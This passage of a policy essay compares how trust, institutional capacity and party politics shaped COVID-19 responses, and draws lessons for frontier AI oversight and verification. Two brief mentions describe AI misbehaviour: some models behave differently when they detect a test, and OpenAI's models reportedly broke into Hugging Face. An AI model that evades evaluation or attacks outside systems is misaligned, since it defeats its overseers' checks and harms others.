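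A person may trust epidemiologists but distrust the prime minister, so a survey that asks only about "the government" mixes two attitudes. Trust might also affect which measures a government chooses, how well people comply, and how many fall ill or die. *Trust and the Coronavirus Pandemic* (Devine, Gaskell and colleagues, 2021), an early review of 12 papers, found that higher trust was associated with later restrictions, but also with better compliance and lower mortality.

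### The study of 177 countries

The best-known estimate of how much trust mattered comes from *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022), which covers 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers took modelled estimates of infections, which account for people who never took a test, and adjusted each country's rate for conditions its government could not quickly change, such as season, altitude, income and population density. They then tested whether the adjusted rates were associated with each of 28 other factors, one at a time, including hospital beds, democracy, corruption and trust. With so many tests, some associations would appear by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.0018 instead of the usual 0.05.

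Countries where people trusted the government or one another more had fewer infections. Neither kind of trust was associated with a lower death rate among infected people, which suggests that trust affected whether people caught the virus more than how well hospitals treated them. Rankings of pandemic preparedness predicted neither infections nor the death rate among infected people.

The study estimated how many infections would have been avoided if every country had at least as much trust as Denmark, which is at about the 75th percentile. If the associations are causal, Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by 12.9% (uncertainty interval 5.7% to 17.8%), and Danish levels of trust in other people would have reduced them by 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%). The study puts the global total at 433 infections per 1,000 people, so these are reductions of roughly 430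 million and 1.3 billion infections. The two can't be added, because each calculation leaves out the other kind of trust.

The study compares whole countries and was not designed to show causes. In its data, low trust in other people correlated closely with income inequality and corruption. People in very unequal countries may catch the virus more often because they cannot afford to stay home, regardless of how much they trust others.

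Controlling the virus may also have increased trust in governments. The trust surveys date from 2017 to 2021, so some people answered after the pandemic had begun. Bollyky, however, told reporters that the study looked only at factors in place before the pandemic, according to IBJ's *Researchers are asking why some countries were better prepared for COVID*. Devine and colleagues report that trust in political authorities rose in many countries after the first outbreaks. If some of that trust came from a government's success against the virus, the study would count it as a cause of that success when it was a result.

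The infection figures are uncertain. Bollyky and colleagues adjusted them for under-reporting, but the adjustment relies on a model wherever a country has poor records. For Afghanistan, the model estimates 988 infections per 1,000 people, with an interval from 507 to 1,111. Even with both kinds of trust included, about 60% of the variation between countries remained unexplained. The data also stop in September 2021. Vietnam, whose early success Bollyky attributes to very high trust in government, struggled with a surge in the second half of that year, and New Zealand had its large outbreaks later.

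A later study supports the general finding. Casey (2023), in *Covid-19*, looked at deaths instead of infections in a group of mainly advanced countries, and found that trust in government and trust in other people were both associated with fewer deaths. Authoritarian governments did little or no better than high-trust societies.

### Trust as part of state capacity

Some economists think that the *Lancet* study gave too little weight to state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Dolan (2022), in *Trust, state capacity, and the epidemiological mystery of Covid*, repeated the analysis for 152 countries and added an index of how well each state administers, keeps order and manages its money. He confirmed that trust in other people was associated with fewer infections. As state capacity increased, recorded infection rates first rose and then fell.

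Dolan's explanation is that strong states have better health care, which lowers deaths, but also older populations and more complete records, which raise the reported number. His model of reported deaths includes both sets of factors and explains 40% of the variation between countries. Adding trust in government and in other people raises this to 51%. Part of the 40% is almost automatic, though, because a country that records more of its deaths will report more of them. The model is better evidence that trust explains some variation beyond health care and record-keeping than it is of how much state capacity matters.

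Dolan also thinks trust and good government reinforce each other, so some of the benefit of trust comes through better public services. Besley and Dann, two economists at the London School of Economics, made a related argument in January 2022, before the *Lancet* study came out. They treat a population's willingness to cooperate as one part of state capacity, alongside the ability to raise taxes. Complying with a lockdown burdens the individual while the benefits are shared, so each person has a reason to leave it to others. Mutual trust weakens that temptation, and tax revenue lets the state pay people to stay home. Countries with more of either had lower excess mortality, and the link with trust also held among 22 rich democracies. Besley and Dann point out that the Nordic countries combine high trust with generous welfare systems, so a simple comparison cannot separate the effects of the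 two.

This dispute matters for policy. If trust improves outcomes independently of government competence, a poor government might do well in an emergency by communicating honestly. If trust is largely a by-product of competent government, a campaign to increase it will achieve little by itself.

### Trust in agencies and trust in leaders

For *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance*, Badman, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,369 people in 12 countries and territories in the last three months of 2020. Respondents estimated how often they wore masks and kept their distance when health experts would have advised it. They also rated their trust in ten groups, including national leaders, national health institutions, local hospitals and officials, and strangers.

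People who trusted national and local health institutions complied more with COVID-19 measures and had more faith in them. An increase of one standard deviation in trust in national institutions, about 2.2 points on a ten-point scale, was associated with a 4.8-percentage-point increase in belief that the measures were effective. Trust in national leaders did not predict compliance, and its estimated effect was weakly negative. Government transparency helped only where it increased trust in institutions. By itself, it had no effect on behaviour or a slightly harmful one.

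A study of what people did, rather than what they reported, seems to contradict this. In *Trust and Compliance to Public Health Policies in Times of COVID-19*, Bargain and Aminjonov (2020) used Google's phone location data for 233 regions in 19 European countries and a 2016 survey of trust in politicians. They compared regions within the same country, which mostly faced the same national rules. Before the lockdowns, people in high-trust and low-trust regions made similar numbers of trips. Once the lockdowns began, people in high-trust regions made fewer trips to shops, workplaces and stations, and the gap grew as rules became stricter. There was no visible gap for groceries and pharmacies, which the rules allowed people to visit.

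The two results are compatible. Badman and colleagues estimated the effect of trusting leaders among people with the same trust in health agencies. Bargain and Aminjonov did not measure trust in agencies separately, so people in their high-trust regions may also have trusted those agencies more. Both studies also have weaknesses: Badman and colleagues relied on online respondents, who tend to be young and educated and may exaggerate their good behaviour, and Bargain and Aminjonov's high-trust regions may have had more office jobs that people could do from home.

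Other evidence is less favourable to trust. Woelfert and Kunst (2020), in *How Political and Social Trust Can Impact Social Distancing Practices During COVID-19*, surveyed 301 people in Britain during the first wave and found that neither political trust nor trust in other people was by itself associated with more distancing. Among people with little political trust, those who trusted other people more distanced less. Trust in government may even make people less careful. In a ten-country study that Devine and colleagues review, people who trusted their government more saw less risk in the virus. Seyd notes in *Coronavirus restrictions* that early compliance in Britain was high even though trust was fairly low. He still argues that governments need trust to get people to follow the rules and cannot rely on fear instead.

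The results on trust in other people are the most puzzling. Bollyky and colleagues link such trust to far fewer infections across countries, but individuals in Badman's survey who trusted strangers less complied more. People who are wary of strangers have an obvious reason to keep their distance. A pattern across countries need not hold among individuals, and the national figure probably reflects equality and honest government as well as personal caution. This is another reason not to read the 40% as the gain from persuading people to trust their neighbours.

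### Why trust predicts policy poorly

Governments tended to act later in countries where people trusted each other more. Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, counted the confirmed cases in up to 31 European countries on the day each government announced that schools would close. An increase of one standard deviation in trust in other people was associated with 3.4 times as many cases, or about 2.2 times as many after allowing for the date of the first case and for civil freedoms. If cases were doubling every three days, these ratios would mean a delay of roughly three to five days.

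Governments with less trusting populations often acted quickly. *Some European governments acted quickly to fight the pandemic*, an Almendron article for general readers by the same researchers, names Greece and Poland and suggests that both feared their hospitals would soon be overwhelmed. Eastern European countries were also further from the early outbreaks, so an effect of geography may have been mistaken for an effect of trust.

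Higher trust was also associated with looser rules. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer tracked the daily stringency index in 26 European democracies. They conclude that trust in other people made no difference in spring 2020 but was associated with looser rules between October 2020 and May 2021. For the later period, their model implies a stringency score about 4 points lower in the long run for each additional standard deviation of trust. The spring estimate is about 2 points lower but too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the claim that trust began to matter only in later waves is weakly supported.

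Bartolini, Sarracino and Slater (2020), in *Do epidemics impose a trade-off between freedom and health?*, found that among the 27 EU members, more trusting countries had looser rules at the peak of the first wave. New infections also fell faster in those countries. A University of Exeter team that studied more than 150 countries reports that less trusting societies tend to have stricter governments.

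But these averages hide large differences between similar countries. In the surveys, about three in four Danes and more than six in ten Swedes say that most people can be trusted, compared with fewer than one in ten Greeks. Denmark's prime minister announced the closure of schools on 11 March 2020, before the country had recorded a COVID-19 death. Sweden never locked down. Norway and Finland, where people are about as trusting, responded much as Denmark did. Swedish law leaves many decisions to expert agencies, which probably explains more of the difference than trust does.

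High trust can weaken or strengthen a government's reason to issue a legal order instead of advice. Suppose that in a high-trust country advice would prevent 40% of a loss and an order 50%, while in a low-trust country advice would prevent 10% and an order 35%. The order prevents more in the high-trust country, but it improves on advice by only 10 points there, compared with 25 in the low-trust country, so the low-trust government has the stronger reason to issue it. Now suppose that people in the high-trust country take advice lightly but obey the law, so that advice prevents 30% and an order 70%. The order then adds 40 points there, and the high-trust government has the stronger reason. Sweden's government acted on assumptions similar to those in the first case, and Denmark's on assumptions closer to those in the second.

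Trust therefore explains how well people complied, and probably how many became infected, better than it explains which measures a government chose.

### Few developers, many users

Trust mattered so much in the pandemic because success depended on the daily choices of billions of people whom the police could not monitor. A rule about frontier AI has to bind only a few companies, so whether ordinary citizens trust one another hardly affects the outcome. If a regulator orders a developer to test a model before release, that developer's managers and engineers have to comply, and the regulator can fine the company or take it to court if they don't.

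There are two exceptions. First, when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run it and try to remove its safeguards. A rule against removing them would again depend on the behaviour of many people, who are hard to observe. Second, if someone uses AI to attack hospitals or banks, the authorities may need the public to install updates quickly or ignore convincing fake messages. The pandemic evidence on agencies and leaders would then apply directly, and the advice would probably work best if it came from an agency people already trusted.

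Public trust also affects whether voters will accept a government's AI rules. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% did. The share was 89% in India, 22% in Greece and 44% in the United States, where 47% did not trust their country to do so.

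Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a survey by the polling company Ipsos in which only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. This figure may be lower than Pew's partly because Pew asked about the country and Ipsos asked about its government. Neither question separates politicians from a testing institute such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the pandemic studies suggest that people would rate the two differently. Both surveys predate the incidents of summer 2026.

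Pew's most relevant finding for coordination is that a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, while 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, the two less trusted regulators. A government may trust a foreign regulator more than its public does, but public opinion limits what leaders can defend at home. A minister who accepts a US or Chinese regulator's word that a model is safe has to persuade voters who mostly do not trust that regulator.

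### Inspection in place of trust

A government that limits its own developers gives up some benefits, and risks falling behind if a rival only pretends to do the same. Suppose a government gains 3 units if both sides keep to a limit, loses 5 if it alone does so, and gets nothing if it refuses. If q is its estimate of the chance that the rival complies, it should agree when 3q − 5(1 − q) is above zero, that is, when q is above 62.5%. A government that puts the chance at 40% will refuse, even though both sides would gain if both kept to the limit.

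Now suppose that inspectors would catch a cheating rival 80% of the time, early enough to cut the loss from 5 to 1. The average loss from being cheated is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The government should agree when q is above 1.8/4.8, or 37.5%, so the one that puts the chance at 40% now accepts. The rival is no more honest than before, but the agreement needs less trust. (Inspection would probably also raise q, because a rival that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat.)

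The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in this way when they trusted each other very little. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, each sent inspectors to the other's bases to watch the weapons being destroyed, and by 1991 they had eliminated 2,692 missiles. Inspections ended in 2001, so when the United States later accused Russia of building a forbidden missile and Russia denied it, no inspectors were on site to help settle the dispute. The treaty collapsed in 2019.

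AI is harder to inspect than missiles. A model is a file that its owner can copy, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. But training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are much harder to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six approaches that states could combine, including security features built into the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. According to the report, much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced a serious attempt to defeat it. Inspectors would also have to protect trade and military secrets, or no government would let them in.

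Governments currently depend on what developers tell them, and events in 2026 showed the limits of this. In July, Hugging Face's staff had to discover and disclose the breach themselves, and outsiders cannot see the records that would show why OpenAI paused training in September. The developers who signed the Paris Call made promises about disclosure and testing, but the Call sets up no body to check that they keep them.

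Verification still requires some trust, because each side has to believe the inspectors. This takes less trust than believing a rival government, and the pandemic studies give some reason to think that an expert body can earn it where politicians cannot. Britain's testing institute could not fill this role for China by itself, nor could a Chinese institute for the United States, so the inspectors would have to include people from both sides or come from a body that both had helped to design.

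The public trust that made COVID-19 lockdowns work matters little to whether a few frontier AI developers obey a rule, except where they publish their models' weights. But how far governments trust each other and developers' reports will keep pushing governments towards different policies until inspectors whom both sides accept can examine the strongest models and the data centres that train them.

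## Institutional capacity and who makes the decision

In October 2019, weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on how ready they were for an epidemic. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. In the first year of the pandemic both had some of the highest death rates among rich countries.

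### What the preparedness scores missed

The index used public documents to score countries in six areas: prevention, detection and reporting, rapid response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider risk environment.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with COVID-19 deaths per head in 20 European countries. In July 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per head, with a correlation coefficient (r, which runs from −1 to +1) of +0.52. By the end of the year there was no relationship. In 2021, higher scores went with fewer deaths, with r at −0.55 by July and −0.71 by the end of the year. The virus had reached the low-scoring countries later. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia had some of the lowest death rates in July 2020 and some of the highest a year later.

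The later figures still don't show that preparedness saved lives, because income per head predicted excess deaths in these countries about as well as the index did. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that across 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly disappeared among rich countries and among poorer ones. The *Lancet* study of 177 countries also found that preparedness rankings predicted little.

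Goldschmidt argues that a useful score would have to forecast what a government will do with its capabilities, and he doubts that anyone can do this. American testing is an example. Since 2004 US law had let regulators authorise medical products quickly in an emergency. But in February 2020 the first test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were faulty, and until 29 February the drug regulator did not let hospital laboratories use their own tests without its prior approval. South Korea, which found its first case at almost the same time as the United States, had approved a commercial kit on 4 February.

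### South Korea after MERS

South Korea could move that fast because of an earlier failure. In 2015 a single traveller brought in MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, which spread mainly through hospitals. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* reports 186 cases and 38 deaths. Government auditors later concluded that officials had started investigating the outbreak late and stopped too early, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*. Companies also had no quick way to get a test approved.

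The government changed three things.

1. A revised law gave the Korea Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (KCDC) authority over regional governments, hospitals and private firms in an outbreak. Officials could publish a patient's movements, and people in quarantine became entitled to paid leave.
2. The budget for infectious diseases and quarantine rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, and almost half of it went to research, including research on tests. The health ministry and local governments hired outbreak investigators.
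3. Two new clauses in the medical-device rules let the regulator waive its usual examination of a test kit in an emergency. Approval could then take one or two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*.

*Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020) describes how South Korean officials invited about 20 biotech firms to a meeting early in the outbreak, shared what they knew about the virus and promised fast approval. A prototype was ready a week later. Officials expected the first kits to be flawed, so more than 100 laboratories cross-checked the results. By 27 February four makers had approval, and the country was soon running 15,000 to 20,000 tests a day. New cases passed 800 a day in late February, during an outbreak in Daegu, and then fell without a long lockdown.

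*COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026) reports 30,605 COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, about 59 per 100,000 people. The American rate is well over 300. Most of the Korean deaths came in 2022, when the milder Omicron variant spread through a largely vaccinated population.

With only one country's record, we cannot separate the effect of the legal reforms from that of a public that remembered MERS and already wore masks. The sequence of events is still strong evidence that the reforms sped up testing, because firms could not have sold kits in early February under the 2015 rules. The reforms also reduced privacy. Parliament later told officials to publish only essential details of patients' movements and to delete them afterwards.

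### Taiwan after SARS

SARS, another coronavirus disease, infected 346 people in Taiwan in 2003. National and local officials had overlapping powers, and the authorities' lockdown of a Taipei hospital is still controversial. The government rewrote its disease-control law afterwards, as Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*. The health ministry alone now decides whether an outbreak is an emergency, and a single command centre coordinates the other ministries. A network of designated hospitals kept isolation rooms ready.

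*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* (Lin, Braund and colleagues, 2020) covers the first 50 days of the outbreak. On 31 December 2019, health officers began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers. On 15 January, the government put the new disease in a legal category that requires doctors to report suspected cases within 24 hours and lets officials impose quarantine. It opened a command centre on 20 January, a day before Taiwan confirmed its first case.

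Officials then linked travel records to the national health insurance database, so that doctors opening a patient's file could see any recent trip to China. In February they searched the same database for people with severe respiratory illness who had tested negative for flu. Of the 113 they found, one had COVID-19, and tests on that patient's family found three more infections that would otherwise have been missed. By 18 February Taiwan had 22 confirmed cases, only five of them caught locally. By 6 June it had 440 cases and seven deaths (Hwang, Lin and colleagues, 2020, *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*).

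Taiwan acted before anyone had proved that the virus passed between people. Lin, Wu and Wu attribute this not only to capacity but also to the memory of SARS, Taiwan's exclusion from the WHO and its government's suspicion of reassurance from Beijing. They also criticise some of the measures. Officials published the names of some people in quarantine without a legal basis, and people affected by the data-linking could not appeal. The early success did not last. Taiwan had recorded about 15,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2022, nearly all of them that year, after Omicron got past its border controls.

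### Capable states did not choose stricter rules

Taiwan and New Zealand both have effective governments and both kept deaths low in 2020, but Taiwan avoided lockdowns and New Zealand relied on them. *COVID-19 and the state* (Gisselquist and Vaccaro, 2021) compares countries using separate measures of a state's capacity to provide services, its authority to enforce rules and its legitimacy among its people. Neither capacity nor authority was clearly related to how strict a government's COVID-19 rules were or how generous its economic support was. Governments with more legitimacy had looser rules and gave more support.

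Capacity did matter for health. States with greater capacity had more recorded deaths on average, but fewer cases and deaths once the researchers adjusted for differences such as the age of the population. The data end in November 2020, before vaccines were rolled out, and the main measures of state capacity date from 2015.

Bosancianu, Dionne and colleagues had found the same reversal in *Political and Social Correlates of Covid-19 Mortality* (June 2020). They saw no relationship between strictness and deaths, and they explain why nobody should expect a simple one. One government may need harsh rules because it acted late, while another can keep its rules mild because it tests and traces well. A high stringency score can therefore be a sign of failure. Capacity gave a government more options, but its choice depended on who was deciding and what they feared most.

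### Who could order a closure

Denmark, Norway and Sweden are very similar countries. They have universal health care, high trust and related languages, and they ranked 8th, 16th and 7th in the 2019 index. But in March 2020 Denmark and Norway closed schools at every level, while Sweden kept its primary schools open.

Laage-Thomsen and Frandsen (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes*, surveyed 232 experts in medicine, public health and economics across the three countries at the end of 2020. They found no evidence that differences in the experts' policy preferences explained the split, and they point instead to how each state organises its decisions. However, only 24% of the invited experts replied, and the survey took place eight months after the closures. It also measured opinion across whole professions, when a few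 senior agency officials' views may have mattered far more.

*Social Distancing Policies in the Coronavirus Battle* explains that in Sweden only the government as a whole, not an individual minister, can give orders to a public agency, and only in general terms. According to *Implementation of a broad public health approach to COVID-19 in Sweden*, the constitution does not allow a state of emergency in peacetime, and the law on communicable diseases relies mainly on voluntary action. The Public Health Agency therefore shaped most of the response, and it preferred advice to orders.

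Danish agencies give independent advice but work under ministers. The closures that the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, announced on 11 March went further than the Danish Health Authority wanted. In leaked emails, the health ministry's top civil servant told the authority's head, Søren Brostrøm, to put aside his usual sense of proportion and adopt an "extreme precautionary principle" (The Local, *Leaked mails reveal battle over Denmark's lockdown*, 2020). An evaluation for the Danish parliament criticised Frederiksen for presenting the decision as the authorities' recommendation. She denied having given that impression and said that politicians had made the decision (The Local, *Danish prime minister rejects criticism over first lockdown announcement*, 2021). According to an article on Verfassungsblog, the criticism faded because the strategy had worked.

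Norway took a middle route. Its health agency, the Directorate of Health, formally ordered the closures on 12 March, in close contact with ministers, although the national public health institute had favoured milder steps. A commission of inquiry later concluded that the government should have made such a serious decision itself. Yet Norway's measures were almost identical to Denmark's, and it also restricted travel within the country. Giving the decision to an agency therefore does not by itself lead to mild rules. Sweden had both a powerful agency that preferred advice to rules and a law that offered few ways to overrule that agency quickly.

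### What the Swedish commission concluded

Sweden's COVID-19 Commission (2022), which the government set up to examine the response, thought the constitutional obstacles were real but that the government should have been able to overcome them. In the Commission's view, the government had relied too heavily on the Public Health Agency, where one person, the director-general, was responsible for the assessments. The Commission also thought a legal basis for closing shopping centres and restaurants should have existed by mid-March 2020. The government did not start work on such a law until August, and the law took effect in January 2021.

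The commission nevertheless judged the voluntary approach "fundamentally correct", and it approved of keeping schools open for younger children. It found the measures of February and March too few and too late, since nobody had a workable plan for protecting old people while the virus spread. It was not convinced that long or repeated lockdowns are necessary, because many countries that imposed them had more deaths than Sweden.

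Excess deaths support parts of both cases. *Excess mortality in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Forthun, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) uses weekly deaths and adjusts all figures to the age and sex mix of Denmark's population. It includes Finland, which also closed its schools.

| Excess deaths per 100,000 people | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2020–2022 (95% prediction interval) |
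|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 1 | 33 | 52 | 86 (−17 to 190) |
| Norway | 6 | 27 | 88 | 121 (0 to 242) |
| Sweden | 75 | 17 | 25 | 117 (−6 to 240) |
| Finland | 15 | 45 | 130 | 190 (59 to 321) |

Over the three years, Sweden did about as well as Norway, but the intervals are too wide to rank the countries with confidence. In a second estimate, from *The aftermath of COVID-19*, Sweden, Norway and Denmark are also at similar levels, and Finland is at about twice that level.

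Sweden's excess deaths came much earlier than Norway's. *Sweden's excess mortality in 2020–2022 and reporting in the media* attributes 60% of Sweden's excess deaths to 2020, and 80% of Norway's to 2022, after both countries had lifted their restrictions. Two countries can have the same total even if people in one died two years sooner. Many of those who died in Norway in 2022 were frail people whom the closures had probably protected until then, giving them the chance to be vaccinated. Some of Sweden's excess deaths in 2020 were also due to other causes, including unusually few deaths the year before and the many families who came home from skiing in northern Italy as the virus was spreading there. The comparison is fair evidence that early closures postponed deaths, but weak evidence of how many they prevented altogether.

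### Britain's lost month

Britain had strong science, a national health service and the second-highest preparedness score, and its ministers had the power to act. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, in 2024, found that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because officials had planned for influenza and expected to manage its spread more than stop it. The inquiry's November 2025 report examined the decisions made during the pandemic and described the response of all four governments as "too little, too late".

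According to the Inquiry, the seriousness of the threat should have been clear by the end of January 2020, and February was "a lost month". It describes a toxic and chaotic culture at the centre of the UK government, where the loudest voices often prevailed. It also concludes that the lockdown of 23 March might have been shorter, or even unnecessary, if ministers had introduced milder measures sooner, such as isolating the households of people with symptoms. Nobody can test that claim directly, and it assumes people would have followed such advice in early March, but it fits South Korea's experience, where early action made harsher measures unnecessary.

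### The bodies that test AI

For frontier AI, as in the pandemic, governments need people who can assess the danger and an official with the power to act on their findings. Three public bodies do most of the oversight of models from American and European developers. The funding and staffing figures are the latest firm ones, from one or two years ago.

| Body | Resources | Access to models | Powers over developers |
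|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff (2025) | By agreement with developers | None |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor (2024) | By agreement with developers | None of its own |
| European AI Office | More than 125 staff for all its work on AI (2025) | Can demand it by law | Can seek information, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer |

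The British institute probably has the most testing experience. Its December 2025 report drew on evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. But it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or delay a release, so it depends on developers' cooperation, much as a pandemic laboratory would if hospitals could choose whether to send it samples.

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the strongest powers on paper, but the EU's AI Act phases them in. The act became law in August 2024. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under it since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such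 as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product.

When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the Commission's power to penalise developers would not take effect for another 12 days. The act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is unclear how much the office could have done about the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

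### Washington's voluntary review

The United States, by contrast, has used strong powers without settled rules. Under the voluntary reviews that Trump ordered in June 2026, developers would give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent department, used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two models. These laws restrict the sale or transfer of sensitive goods and technology abroad, and Congress did not design them for judging whether a model is safe. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

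*Lawfare* has a good case for calling this licensing in practice, because a developer that has seen a rival lose two products is unlikely to treat a request for early access as optional. But a licensing system normally has published criteria and a way to appeal. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about how its framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

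In March 2020, Denmark's political leaders also went beyond a formal process and acted very quickly, which probably saved lives that spring. But a parliamentary evaluation followed within a year, and anyone could see which schools had closed and when they reopened. By contrast, foreign governments cannot tell what evidence led Washington to act against Anthropic's models, or what would lead it to act again, so they can hardly match their own thresholds to Washington's.

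### Arrangements on paper

Most countries have less capacity than these three. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses 22 indicators to assess how ready 24 countries were on 31 August 2026. The Conference is an international organisation based in Beijing, and Chinese companies and institutes contributed heavily to the assessment, alongside researchers from Europe and elsewhere.

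About two thirds of the countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, and more than half took part in international mechanisms. Only about a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks and practising a joint response. Around a fifth had stable arrangements for controlling how a model is deployed. Richer countries scored higher overall.

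The assessment relies on public documents, as the Global Health Security Index did, so it may repeat the index's mistake. Such documents can show that a country has an office for incident reports, but not whether a minister would act on a report. The assessment explicitly does not rank countries, which is wise given how quickly the events of 2020 discredited the index's ranking. Its low scores are more informative than its high ones, because a government without a written procedure for reporting incidents is unlikely to improvise a good one.

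Every country needed its own laboratories in 2020, but few need to build a full testing institute for AI if they can use the results of one they trust. Several institutes already run joint tests through an international network. However, a country cannot make up for tests that are not done elsewhere. South Korea could reform its system after MERS because the patients, hospitals and test makers were all under its own law. After the incidents of 2026, Finland or Kenya could pass an equally good law and still have no say over how an American company contains a model during testing.

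The COVID-19 lesson about institutional capacity therefore applies to frontier AI only if a testing body has a legal right to examine the strongest models before release and a named official has the power to act on its findings. Without both, more staff and money will not produce what South Korea and Taiwan achieved. The lesson about who decides applies regardless. The UK, the US and the EU have given the decision to different authorities, and they will probably keep responding differently to the same test result until they agree in advance what it should trigger.

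## Party politics and leaders

In March 2020 American governors decided when to close schools and restaurants, and Republican governors tended to act later than Democratic ones. *Pandemic Politics* (Adolph, Amano and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of neighbouring Tennessee and Kentucky, which found their first cases on 5 and 6 March. Kentucky's Democratic governor declared an emergency at once and closed bars and restaurants on 16 March. Tennessee's Republican governor waited a week to declare an emergency and closed bars and restaurants on 22 March.

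### How a technical question becomes partisan

Most people cannot judge for themselves whether a mask stops a virus, so they rely on sources they trust. A question becomes politicized when people's views on it begin to follow their party or leader. A leader takes a side, supporters adopt it, and they then judge new evidence partly by who reports it.

This can happen even when everyone is rational. Suppose two voters both start out thinking there is a 50% chance that masks work. A health agency says they do and a party leader says they don't. The first voter believes the leader is right 80% of the time and the agency 60%, while the second believes the agency is right 80% of the time and the leader 60%. If each updates correctly on both statements, the first ends up at 27% and the second at 73%. Now the agency reports a new study in favour of masks. The first voter rises to 36% and the second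 to 91%, so the study widens the gap between them from about 45 points to 55.

Republicans are not generally less afraid of disease than Democrats. Adolph and colleagues cite a finding that more Republicans worried about Ebola under Barack Obama than about COVID-19 under Donald Trump, although Ebola killed only two people in the United States.

### Governors and the first closures

Adolph and colleagues recorded when each of the 50 states announced five measures between 26 February and 23 March 2020: limits on gatherings, school closures, restaurant restrictions, closures of non-essential businesses and stay-at-home orders. They used the same kind of model as the study of copying among OECD countries.

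A Republican governor was 49.7% less likely than a Democratic one to announce a measure on any given day (confidence interval 24.1% to 68.2%), which meant an average delay of about two days. Case counts mattered much less. A state with four confirmed cases acted less than half a day later than a state with 426. The party effect remained when the researchers controlled for Trump's 2016 vote share, the size of Fox News's audience or the number of intensive-care beds, so a governor's party seems to have mattered apart from the views of the state's voters.

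By 23 March, 48 states had closed their schools, so the parties differed more in timing than in substance. But if infections grow by 8% to 26% a day, a two-day delay in a fully effective response raises the peak by 17% to 59%. With masks the delay was much longer, as Republican governors took nearly 30 days more on average to require them indoors, according to a University of Washington study that Eckart (2020) describes.

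### What voters did

The public split almost as early. *Partisanship, health behavior, and policy attitudes* reports that in the first weeks of the pandemic, Democrats were more worried than Republicans and more likely to have changed their habits. Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues (2020) tracked about 15 million smartphones a day from March to May. People in counties that had voted for Trump in 2016 physically distanced 14% less than people in counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton. The gap widened over time and persisted under stay-at-home orders. Infections and deaths later grew faster in the Trump-voting counties.

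Counties differ in many ways besides their politics, and a rural county may need less distancing. Studies of individuals avoid some of this problem. In a July 2020 poll cited in *Homelessness, Politics, and Policy*, 86% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said they wore a mask whenever they went out and might meet others. By May 2021, 74.0% of Democrats and 57.1% of Republicans reported being vaccinated, according to *Partisan differences in health behaviors can impact respiratory disease dynamics*.

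Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, tested whether the difference caused deaths. They linked 538,159 deaths in Florida and Ohio between 2018 and 2021 to 2017 voter files. They then calculated excess deaths among each party's voters relative to 2018 and 2019, and adjusted the gap between the parties for age and state.

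| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted gap in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 to March 2021 | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 (−2.5 to 0.3) |
| April to December 2021, after all adults could be vaccinated | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 (6.0 to 9.3) |

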